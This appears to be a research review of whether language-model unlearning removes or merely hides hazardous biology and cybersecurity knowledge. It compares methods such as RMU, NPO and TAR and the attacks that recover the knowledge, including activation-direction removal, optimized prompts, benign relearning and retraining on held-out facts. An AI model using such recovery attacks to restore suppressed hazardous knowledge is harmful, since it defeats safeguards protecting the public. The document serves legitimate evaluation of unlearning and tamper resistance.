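# Method choice and uneven tuning in studies finding that language model unlearning only hides knowledge

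## The claim that unlearning only hides knowledge, and what could undercut it

Machine unlearning is a family of procedures for removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work responded to privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand that their data be deleted, but a model trained on that data may still reproduce it. Copyright disputes were another motive. Large language models added a safety motive, because their training text includes material on pathogens and computer intrusion, and developers would like to delete that knowledge without the cost of retraining from scratch.

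Successful removal means different things for privacy and for safety. A privacy request names particular documents, and the ideal result is the model a developer would get by retraining from scratch without them. That model may still answer questions about a removed document correctly, because other documents contain the same information. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call the goal of matching the retrained model "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behavior that the examples represent. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should instead refer only to deleting the influence of a precisely specified dataset. The dispute over whether unlearning only hides knowledge is mostly about dangerous knowledge, wherever the model learned it, so the usage of Triantafillou and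 colleagues fits better.

An unlearning method usually uses a forget set, which contains data on the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains data on the knowledge to keep. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of forgetting enhanced pandemic pathogens while retaining general biology. Safety researchers often test the result on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a method looks successful when WMDP accuracy drops to about that level while scores on general knowledge hold up. Another benchmark, TOFU, consists of facts about invented authors that researchers first fine-tune into a model and then unlearn.

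### Hiding and removal

That drop in accuracy could mean that the knowledge has been removed from the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The knowledge could also be hidden, meaning that it is still in the weights but does not show in normal use.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the distinction exact. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the fact if and only if

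$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine a second world in which the year was 1949, and run the same training and the same unlearning there. If the fact is gone, the two sets of weights differ only through the randomness of training, and somebody who inspected them with unlimited skill could not tell which world they came from. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

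*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-parameter model to show that weights can retain information that the output barely reveals. The parameter starts at zero and is itself the model's prediction. One training step on a sensitive label $Y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, moves the parameter to $\eta Y$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Every later step on harmless data, whose labels are all zero, multiplies it by $1-\eta$. With a step size of 0.1 and fifty harmless steps, the prediction ends up about 0.0005 away from zero. An output test would find no knowledge of the label, but the parameter still holds all the information about it, because its sign matches that of $Y$.

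Rosati and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake. Quick relearning, meaning recovery after fine-tuning on a small amount of data, does not by itself show that a model kept the knowledge, though researchers often treat it as a sign that it did. How fast a model learns depends on how its parameters respond to training as well as on what they encode. Rosati and colleagues construct a model with zero mutual information that reaches the target behavior after one gradient step.

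Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, T and V, so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other. The method unlearns both. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V, which is called retraining on T (RTT). If facts in V come back, the weights must have held them. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after RTT, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after RTT. For knowledge from pretraining, Deeb and Roger report a rate of at least 88%. They concede that a low rate would not prove the facts were removed, since a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might yield a low rate with every fact still in place.

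Other researchers look for leftover knowledge in the model's internal activations. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) defines residual knowledge as the information about a target that the representations of the original and the unlearned model still share. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains that so much might remain because a change to the decoder, which turns internal states into output, can suppress an answer, while the information in the hidden states depends on the rest of the network. Activations can reveal hidden knowledge, but failing to find it there does not establish that it was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that probes, small classifiers that read activations, find little knowledge in some unlearned models even though jailbreak prompts can still extract it.

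### The methods and the attacks

Five families of method matter for the dispute.

- Gradient difference runs training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set, by minimizing $-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. With $\alpha = 0$ it becomes plain gradient ascent.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also pushes down the probability of the forget-set answers, but measures that probability against the original model's. The push fades as the answers become unlikely, and the model degrades much more slowly than under gradient ascent.
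- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a few layers so that forget-set text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while activations on retain-set text stay near their old values.
- Training on wrong answers fine-tunes the model on false statements. Deeb and Roger write one text for every incorrect option of a multiple-choice question.
- Methods trained against attack take aim at later fine-tuning. Tampering attack resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that they gain little; representation noising (RepNoise) pursues the same end by pushing the activations on harmful text toward noise.

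*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, classes gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU and wrong-answer training as attempts to suppress it. A method's aim is a poor guide to its effect, though. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest level of its scale, where the model only stops producing the content under standard prompts. The classification still matters for interpreting negative results. RMU's objective rewards scrambled activations and has no term that rewards erasing a fact, so evidence that RMU hides knowledge is weak evidence about methods with a different objective.

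A recovery attack is any prompt, activation change or weight change meant to bring back unlearned knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses all three.

Prompt attacks search for an input that draws out the answer. For example, Łucki and colleagues optimized a string of text to place before the question so that an RMU model would fail to react to the hazardous topic. Che and colleagues observe that nobody can search every possible prompt, so the worst behavior found this way is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce.

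Activation attacks change a model's internal state while it runs, without changing its weights. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, computed the direction in which they differed at each layer, and removed it. For the model unlearned with RMU, this raised accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

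Fine-tuning attacks change the weights, usually by retraining the model on a handful of examples. Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as a failure if at least one attack recovers significant accuracy, provided that the attack leaves the weights unchanged or trains on data with little or no bearing on the target knowledge. Without that condition, an attack could succeed by teaching the model the answers again.

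### What a successful attack proves

The claim that these attacks support has become steadily more general. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) told policymakers that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses more cautious wording, saying that current algorithms "can be non-robust". In the newest assessment, *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) of the AI company Reflection found no method that both removed a capability selectively and withstood attack. They concluded that unlearning after training is not currently enough to support the safety case for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

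If a single attack recovers knowledge from an unlearned model without adding that knowledge itself, the model had kept it, however many other attacks fail. But this conclusion covers only one model, produced by one method at one setting. Claiming that "unlearning methods" in general hide knowledge requires a fair sample of methods, each at its best setting.

Deeb and Roger's own formula for the ideal method has this requirement built in:

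$$U^* = \underset{U}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)} \left[ \text{Accuracy}_V \left( \text{Attack}_T \left( U_{T \cup V}(\theta) \right) \right) \right]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The developer unlearns all the facts in T and V, the attacker uses T to attack the resulting model, and the score is accuracy on V, averaged over random splits. The attacker picks the attack that maximizes this score. The developer, anticipating this, picks the method that minimizes the attacker's best score. In experiments, the nearest equivalent of the attacker's best score is post-attack accuracy, the accuracy on forgotten knowledge after the strongest recovery attack the researchers tried.

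The formula must also limit the loss of retained skills, because a developer could otherwise satisfy it by ruining the model. Proud and Fram require this loss to stay below one limit and the worst case over attacks and question formats to stay below another. Similarly, Deeb and Roger's main results allow retain accuracy to fall by at most 5%.

Now suppose that a study takes one method $U_0$ at fixed settings and searches hard for the best attack. Then

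$$\max_{\text{Attack}} \text{Acc}(U_0) \;\geq\; \min_{U} \max_{\text{Attack}} \text{Acc}(U).$$

The left side is what the study estimates, and the right side is what a claim about unlearning in general requires. The best method can do no worse than $U_0$, but it might do much better, and the study can't be used to estimate how much. Poor tuning also matters. If the attack is poorly tuned, the model appears to retain less knowledge than it does, whereas a poorly tuned unlearning method makes unlearning look less effective than it can be. So a study that tries dozens of attack settings against one default method is biased toward finding that knowledge was only hidden.

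The tuning budget and the selection target show how strong that lean is. The tuning budget is the number of settings that researchers try, for a method or an attack, before they report one result. The selection target is the score they use to choose which setting to report. A large budget helps little if the target is wrong. For example, a developer who picks the setting with the lowest accuracy on ordinary questions may discard one that would have kept accuracy low after an attack.

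A fair reply is that nobody can compute the minimum over all methods, since it includes methods not yet invented, and that demanding it would make unlearning impossible to refute. A company about to publish a particular set of weights only needs to know whether those weights leak. Experiments can test whether strong methods fail even with good settings. If they keep failing, the general claim is reasonable.

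Failed attacks also need careful interpretation. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of lost accuracy, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general behavior, and versions that unlearning had barely changed had nothing to regain. A small gain is therefore not evidence of removal unless we also know the model's accuracy before the attack and whether its general behavior was intact. Testing every method with the same modest attack budget also lets researchers rank the methods, but it doesn't show how well any of them would withstand a more determined attacker.

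### The four parts of the objection

The finding that unlearning only hides knowledge may reflect how researchers ran the studies more than what unlearning can do. This objection has four parts: method choice, tuning, model size and forget domain. If the objection is right about method choice or tuning, the studies never tested unlearning at its best. The concern about model size and forget domain is that the results could be correct for the models and facts tested but not hold for others.

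Method choice is a problem if researchers keep attacking the same weak target. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes RMU as the most common baseline for post-training unlearning in evaluations of tamper resistance. The strongest support for the objection would be a published method that earlier studies skipped and that keeps accuracy near chance after their attacks while leaving the model useful. The objection would be weaker if the attacks broke the strongest methods in every family, including those trained to resist attack. Che and colleagues' benchmark of eight methods is an obvious place to look.

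There is good reason to worry about tuning. Ren and colleagues note that gradient ascent is highly sensitive to its settings. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which examines nine unlearning methods on models that handle both images and text, found that one shared configuration could support contradictory conclusions about which algorithm was better. Without proper tuning, many configurations forgot indiscriminately, but after a separate search for each method, the strongest ones forgot selectively. However, those scores were measured before any attack, and the paper partly attributes the sensitivity to multimodal unlearning being harder than text-only unlearning. A method that failed at its default settings but held once researchers had tuned it for post-attack accuracy would confirm the concern about tuning. High recovery across a wide range of settings, including ones harsh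 enough to damage performance on the retain set, would count heavily against it.

Tuning the attack can also distort the results. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model. The natural check is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. If that model also ends up with the right answers, the attack has taught them, and the apparent recovery is not evidence of what unlearning left behind.

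The main experiments used models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Łucki and colleagues attacked a 7-billion-parameter model, Deeb and Roger worked mainly with an 8-billion one, and Proud and Fram tested models from 67 million to 8 billion. If the objection about model size is right, recovery should get harder as models grow, with the method and tuning effort held equal. Evidence that the difficulty stays the same well past 8 billion parameters would refute it.

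Glarou and Jaggi ran a small version of that experiment. They trained models of four sizes, from 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, on text with medical documents filtered out. Then they counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to match one trained without the filter. Adding RMU after training multiplied the count by 1.34 at the smallest size and 1.47 at the largest. Suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining multiplied it by about 3 at the smallest size and about 20 at the largest. Scale made a large difference to suppression during pretraining but little to RMU. The RMU result is evidence against the objection, but the largest model tested had only about a billion parameters.

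The last part of the objection is that results on multiple-choice biology questions may not carry over to other facts, or to skills. The objection would be stronger if the same methods, under the same attacks, showed low recovery on another kind of knowledge and kept the model intact. One candidate is facts that Deeb and Roger fine-tuned into the model themselves, which came back much less often after two of their three methods. Such facts call for caution because, according to Ren and colleagues, almost any further training can make a model lose what it recently learned.

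Skills are a harder test, and the early evidence on them favors the claim that unlearning only hides knowledge. Proud and Fram used RMU on a single layer of an 8-billion-parameter model to degrade its ability to write Perl programs. All five runs reached the target without exceeding the limits on damage to other skills, but in each case the model regained at least half of the lost performance after fine-tuning on 8 examples. To refute this part of the objection, similar results would have to recur across many facts and skills that models acquired in pretraining, since that is where the dangerous knowledge comes from.

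## Which unlearning methods were attacked

RMU is the only method that all the main negative studies attacked. Łucki and colleagues tested it alongside NPO, and Deeb and Roger tested it with two others. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) focused on methods related to gradient ascent and covered RMU briefly. Che and colleagues compared eight methods. Of two later studies, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve, and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven, counting variants.

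The table below shows which studies attacked the best-known methods. Three of these methods have not come up yet in this report. Representation rerouting trains the model until its activations on forget-set text point in a direction unrelated to their original one. Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate somebody who doesn't know the subject. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer one response over another, and in these studies the preferred response to a forget-set question is a refusal.

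| Method | Łucki and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Che and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent or gradient difference | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| NPO or a variant | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| RMU | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation rerouting | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| ELM | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| TAR | – | – | yes | yes | – |
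| RepNoise | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Refusal training with DPO | yes | – | – | yes | – |

The most awkward gap is that the benchmark by Che and colleagues leaves out NPO, the method that best withstood the attacks by Łucki and colleagues.

### Who trained the attacked models

Łucki and colleagues attacked RMU, which they considered the most powerful method for unlearning hazardous knowledge at the time. They used a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr that RMU's developers had released. For RMU, they therefore avoided the objection that the researchers may have trained the unlearned model badly, which studies face when they train their own.

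NPO was popular for removing facts and concepts, but nobody had established how well it worked on hazardous knowledge, so Łucki and colleagues trained an NPO model themselves. They also trained a model with DPO, an ordinary safety training method, to see whether unlearning resisted attack any better. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology and 58.1% on MMLU.

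| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology before attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| MMLU before attack | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

Five samples restored about 94% of the accuracy the RMU model had lost, about half of what the NPO model had lost, and about four fifths of what the safety-trained model had lost. Ten samples from the retain set, which does not overlap with the hazardous material, restored about two thirds of the NPO model's lost accuracy. With 1,000 such samples, all three models recovered completely.

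The model from its method's own developers did worst and one that the attackers had trained did best, contrary to what one would expect from the complaint about bad training. It is still unclear how much better NPO could have done with more tuning. The appendix describes "a limited hyperparameter search" over the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the mixture of training data, the weight on the retain set, and the parameter $\beta$, which controls how far the model may drift from the original. Łucki and colleagues added the retain-set term because plain NPO had wrecked the model in pilot runs. They list the winning values but not how many combinations they tried. They say they mixed the data to balance forgetting and usefulness, and they don't mention selecting for accuracy after an attack.

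The two models also trained on different data, the RMU checkpoint on raw documents and the NPO model on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o-mini had written from WMDP's papers. WMDP is itself a multiple-choice test, so some of NPO's advantage could come from the format of its data rather than from its objective.

Łucki and colleagues nevertheless saw signs of "deep unlearning" in NPO and suggested that gradient ascent might be a promising way to erase knowledge, but the evidence for this is thin. The NPO model had lost six points on MMLU, compared with one for RMU, so part of its resistance may have come from damage to the model. Its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 42.6% to 32.7%, and five samples brought it back to 40.0%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The gap on those questions is small and the results are noisy, but they don't suggest that NPO erases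 knowledge in general.

### Gradient ascent and benign relearning

Hu and colleagues attacked NPO and related methods more directly. Their attack, benign relearning, fine-tunes the unlearned model on text that is related to the forgotten material but does not contain the answers. For WMDP, they picked 15 questions, found public articles on the same topics, and had a GPT model write general background paragraphs from them. They then asked the fine-tuned model 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and a language model graded the replies from 1 to 10.

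The original Zephyr model averaged 5.92. After unlearning with NPO it averaged 1, and after benign relearning 5.08. Gradient ascent went from 1.67 to 5.2, and gradient difference from 1.09 to 5.2. Hu and colleagues had unlearned these three models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and they found that LoRA made unlearning especially easy to reverse. But relearning also reversed gradient ascent when unlearning had updated all the weights, raising the average from 1.27 to 6.2. They also tested KL minimization, which penalizes departures from the original model's outputs on retained data, and SCRUB, an older unlearning method. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered the content whatever the unlearning objective had been.

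Hu and colleagues propose a single explanation for why so many methods in this family fail in the same way. The methods all lower the probability of each word in a forget-set text given the words before it. That stops the model from producing the text, but it doesn't break the associations between parts of the text. If fine-tuning revives the first part, the rest can follow.

They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to memorize lists of common names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearning the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared. When the lists had contained the pair seven times, 17 steps of this training made the model produce it for every test prompt. When they had contained it three times, the model produced it for 23% of prompts, and when they had contained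 it once, for none. Relearning therefore works well when the forgotten facts are closely tied to something the attacker can supply.

Two of their other results support the objection about method choice. On TOFU and a task about the Harry Potter books, the attack recovered missing keywords more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but recovery became harder as unlearning went further. RMU also behaved differently from the other methods, in that Hu and colleagues could easily restore its multiple-choice accuracy but could not get the model to complete sentences about the forgotten material. A study that tests only gradient-based methods, or uses only one question format, could miss differences between methods.

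### Eight methods in one benchmark

To measure those differences, Che and colleagues applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using up to 1,600 passages each from WMDP's biology forget set and from Wikipedia. Six of the methods were gradient difference, RMU, RepNoise, ELM, representation rerouting and TAR. The seventh, RMU with latent adversarial training (LAT), runs RMU while an adversary disturbs the model's activations. The eighth, PullBack & proJect (PB&J), learns changes to the activations that hurt forget-set performance as much as possible and other outputs as little as possible.

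They saved eight checkpoints during each training run and added a ninth TAR model that TAR's developers had released, for 65 models in all. They ran eleven attacks on these models, five that search for prompts and six that tamper with activations or weights. Each attack had to work across all questions at once, so that it couldn't succeed by forcing one particular answer.

To rank the methods before any attack, they defined an unlearning score. Let $W$ be accuracy on WMDP biology, $U$ general ability, $M$ the original model and $M'$ the unlearned one. Then

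$$S(M') = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W(\text{random})}$$

The numerator is the accuracy lost on hazardous questions minus the general ability lost. The denominator is the accuracy a model would lose on those questions by falling to chance. The original model scores 0, and a model that guesses on hazardous questions but is otherwise unharmed scores 1. General ability is a weighted average of MMLU (a quarter), AGIEval, another multiple-choice test (a quarter), and MT-Bench (half). MT-Bench grades long written answers, so it also measures loss of fluency.

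The table shows the checkpoint with the best unlearning score for each method. For representation rerouting, WMDP accuracy fell by 0.44 and general ability by about 0.01. Dividing the difference between these two drops by 0.45 gives a score of 0.96, the highest of any method in the table.

| Method | WMDP before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 1) | Unlearning score |
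|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
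| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The two methods that looked best before the attacks, representation rerouting and ELM, scored 0.66 and 0.71 after tampering. The original model also scored 0.71 under tampering, so ELM gave no protection against it. Prompt attacks had barely changed representation rerouting's score, so a developer who tested only with prompts would have concluded that the method worked.

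RMU ended lowest among the models that could still write fluently, but in the results of Łucki and colleagues it recovered more than either alternative. The two studies used different base models, attacks and rival methods, so the order of the methods evidently depends on the setup, and a single ranking is not enough to establish which method is strongest.

Che and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its unlearning score, which does not take attacks into account, so another checkpoint of the same method might have leaked less knowledge under attack.

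### Whether TAR had a fair test

Only TAR stayed near chance. The strongest attack raised its accuracy from 0.28 to just 0.36. But its MT-Bench score had fallen to 0.12, and Che and colleagues found that its output often lacked basic fluency, so they called its robustness unremarkable.

Gradient difference damaged the model as badly as TAR did, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13 and a slightly lower MMLU score, yet tampering brought its WMDP accuracy back to 0.67. Ruined fluency alone evidently doesn't keep multiple-choice accuracy down, so something else in TAR's training slowed recovery. That wasn't necessarily the removal of knowledge, since a model might resist fine-tuning with the knowledge still in place.

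It is unclear whether TAR necessarily ruins the model or whether this was a poor training run. Che and colleagues trained their version for 200 steps with a batch size of two, and other settings might have done less harm. But their nine TAR models also included the developers' release, and they don't say which of the nine supplied the figures in the table. If they chose from all nine, the developers' release also scored no higher than 0.09, so Che and colleagues' training can't be the whole explanation.

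Fan and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with TAR doing much worse than RMU on retained tasks that require written answers. This is weak confirmation, because they took most method-specific settings from Che and colleagues and may have inherited the same fault. The benchmark's TAR model appears to resist these attacks but be useless for anything else. Later tests of the method would need to establish whether a usable TAR model would resist them too.

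### Wider comparisons

Fan and colleagues included NPO, which had been missing from earlier work. They also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and WMDP biology, and they searched over the learning rate and the weight on the retain set. Their twelve methods fall into three families. Gradient difference, NPO and its relatives push the model's outputs away from the original's. RMU, representation rerouting, RMU with LAT, and TAR disrupt its internal representations. ELM, DPO and IDK+AP train it to respond as if it didn't know the answer or to refuse.

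Fan and colleagues also asked for written answers and measured how often a reply implied the correct one. The original model's rate was 0.70. After unlearning, it was 0.38 for ELM, 0.24 for DPO, 0.18 for representation rerouting, 0.16 for RMU, 0.03 for gradient difference and 0.02 for NPO. NPO's near-zero rate may partly reflect incoherent output. In the example they print, the NPO model answers a question about RNA viruses by repeating a meaningless fragment. When they ranked the twelve methods on forgetting and retained ability together, RMU came first.

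One attack then fine-tuned each model on forget-set text for 100 steps. Among methods without special protection, gradient difference and NPO generally withstood this better than RMU, representation rerouting, ELM or DPO, which agrees with Łucki and colleagues' earlier finding for NPO. Another attack fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics and judging the sentiment of film reviews, and NPO did worse than RMU against it. Giving NPO protection against weight changes improved its resistance to both attacks, while adding LAT to RMU did not consistently help.

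Fan and colleagues then repeated the comparison between NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model:

| | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy after unlearning | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| After fine-tuning on forget-set text | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| After fine-tuning on three unrelated tasks | 0.53 to 0.70 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.00 | 0.90 |

After NPO, training the model on mathematics problems or sentiment labels raised its accuracy on pathogen questions from 0.36 to as much as 0.70. Those tasks don't teach anything about pathogens, so the knowledge must have been in the model already, hidden by NPO. NPO had also destroyed the model's ability to do school mathematics. RMU's result is harder to interpret because accuracy barely changed after unrelated training, and the jump to 0.79 followed training on the forget set itself, which could have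 taught the model some of the answers.

Xu and colleagues applied unlearning to computer code and abstracts of scientific papers, mainly in the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. Their six core methods were gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with each of two retain-set terms, NPO with and without a retain-set term, and training on random labels. They later added RMU and three recent methods, UnDIAL, AltPO and PDU. UnDIAL trains the model on an adjusted copy of its own outputs, AltPO rewards alternative answers as well as penalizing the original ones, and PDU treats retained ability as a constraint on the optimization.

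They sort the outcomes by whether the model also lost what it was supposed to keep, and whether relearning with no more data than the forget set contained brought the forgotten material back. With an ideal method, neither would happen.

At a moderate learning rate and after 100 successive unlearning requests, relearning restored nearly all the lost accuracy on the forget set. Gradient ascent had cut Yi-6B's accuracy from 78.9% to 9.1%, and relearning raised it to 80.0%. Relearning also raised accuracy from about 51% to 82.7% after NPO, from 22.1% to 78.5% after RMU, from 27.4% to 79.1% after UnDIAL, from 19.8% to 75.9% after AltPO, and from 14.7% to 72.1% after PDU. In the larger Qwen3-14B, relearning after gradient ascent raised accuracy from 48.4% to 77.0%.

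The core experiments relearned on the forget set itself, so some of the recovery could be fresh learning. Xu and colleagues checked this by varying the relearning data for one gradient-ascent model that had fallen to 0%. The full forget set restored 79.2%, an equal amount of retain-set text 75.9%, and unrelated text 65.7%. Unrelated text can't have taught the model the forgotten abstracts, but this model had also lost its other abilities, so part of the recovery may have been general competence returning rather than the forgotten text.

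At the highest learning rate, however, gradient ascent permanently destroyed Yi-6B. Relearning raised its accuracy to only 2.1% on the forget set and 1.8% on the retain set. PDU at this rate did far more lasting harm to the forgotten material than to the rest. After relearning, forget-set accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 74.8% at the lowest learning rate, while retain-set accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 61.7%. But before relearning, the PDU model scored only 4.8% on the retain set, so no developer would have released it.

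Xu and colleagues report one case that came close to the ideal. They combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which finds the weights with the most influence on the forget set and updates only those. On Yi-6B, forget-set accuracy fell to 27.8% and retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.4%. Relearning on unrelated text raised forget-set accuracy only to 31.5%. The pattern was similar on Qwen3-8B-Base, where relearning raised forget-set accuracy from 48.5% to 53.2% (78.3% before unlearning), and on Llama-3-8B, where it rose from 42.6% to 49.8% (76.4% before unlearning).

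WAGLE is the best candidate so far for a method that the earlier studies missed, but it was tested against an easier attack. The attacker had only unrelated text or half of the retain set, whereas in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Until someone tests WAGLE against an attacker with that much of the forget set, its low recovery can't be counted as evidence of removal. The 14-point loss on the retain set also seems too large to call harmless.

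### What "the strongest method" means

Those who conclude that unlearning only hides knowledge can reply that the attacks broke even the strongest published methods, but whether this is true depends on what "strongest" means.

If "strongest" means the best score before an attack, the reply is correct. Representation rerouting and ELM led the benchmark by Che and colleagues, and both failed under tampering attacks. However, Łucki and colleagues did not attack Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, which they acknowledged had the best results on WMDP in 2024. This method uses a separate classifier to detect forbidden topics and adds noise to the model's input. They left it out because it never changes the model's weights, so it can't have removed anything from them. The exclusion is sensible, but it also shows a problem with this definition of "strongest", because a filter can rank first without removing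 any knowledge from the model.

The reply is also correct if "strongest" means most widely used. RMU has failed in many studies, including in the version from its own developers, and that matters to anyone who relies on it to protect a model with public weights. But a method's popularity isn't evidence that it erases knowledge better than the other available methods.

For the objection, the relevant measure is the lowest accuracy after an attack among equally useful models, and the evidence on that measure partly supports it. Under the weighting that Che and colleagues use for general ability, RMU, RepNoise and RMU with LAT all score about 0.6, and their accuracies after tampering are 0.57, 0.65 and 0.64. Representation rerouting and PB&J score slightly higher on general ability, with accuracies of 0.66 and 0.64 after tampering. All five accuracies are far above chance, so every fluent model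 in that table failed. In the other studies, NPO sometimes leaked less than RMU but did more damage to the model, and nobody has compared the two at equal usefulness.

None of these studies selected models by their accuracy after an attack, so they support only the claim that every usable model they put through a strong fine-tuning attack leaked knowledge it was supposed to have unlearned.

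## How much tuning attacks and defenses received

Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate of at least 88%, which is among the strongest evidence that unlearning only hides knowledge. They attacked each unlearned model with many settings and reported the best score, but they adjusted the unlearning methods mainly through a single coefficient. Whether that imbalance matters depends on how the attack works and on how much trying that many settings can raise the best score by luck.

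### Retraining on T, step by step

Retraining on T (RTT) requires facts that don't help a model guess one another. Deeb and Roger assembled three sets of such facts that models learn in pretraining, all written as multiple-choice questions with four options. One set covers the years of major twentieth-century events. Another regroups the subjects of MMLU into categories with little overlap. The third, WMDP-Deduped, keeps only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, because Deeb and Roger used a deliberately harsh filter to remove questions that test a skill or resemble each other.

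The attack has five steps:

1. Divide the questions into five groups of 157. Four groups (628 questions) form T and the fifth forms V.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite every question as plain sentences, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", and run the unlearning method on the sentences for both T and V.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, this time as multiple-choice questions, and measure its accuracy on V after each pass through the data.
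4. Give the original model the same fine-tuning and the same test.
5. Divide the unlearned model's accuracy on V by the original model's. The result is the recovery rate.

The format changes between steps 2 and 3 because a method that suppresses one wording of a fact has not removed the fact. The questions in T are independent of those in V and don't contain their answers, so RTT can train on hundreds of them for several passes. In an ordinary relearning attack, each extra example raises the risk of teaching the model the answers, so researchers tend to stop early.

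Even an unlearned model that only guesses has a recovery rate well above zero. If the original model scores 70% after RTT, an unlearned model that scores 25% by guessing has a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, or about four fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing. The 88% rate therefore somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back.

RMU and gradient difference clearly lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts before RTT, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After RTT, accuracy on V was close to its original level for all three methods on all three sets. (The 88% does not cover the invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger fine-tuned into the model.) RTT also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the version of Zephyr that RMU's developers released, so a mistake in Deeb and Roger's training of RMU can't explain the result.

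### What each side could adjust

For each unlearned model, Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, each double the one before. They trained for six epochs, or passes through T, at each rate and recorded accuracy on V after every epoch, which gave 36 combinations of learning rate and epoch. They repeated this with a second choice of V, for a total of 12 training runs. The published score is the best one, averaged over the two choices of V, so they used V both to pick the winning setting and to score it.

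The attack actually received somewhat more tuning than this, because Deeb and Roger also compared four ways of computing the loss during RTT and kept the one that recovered the most.

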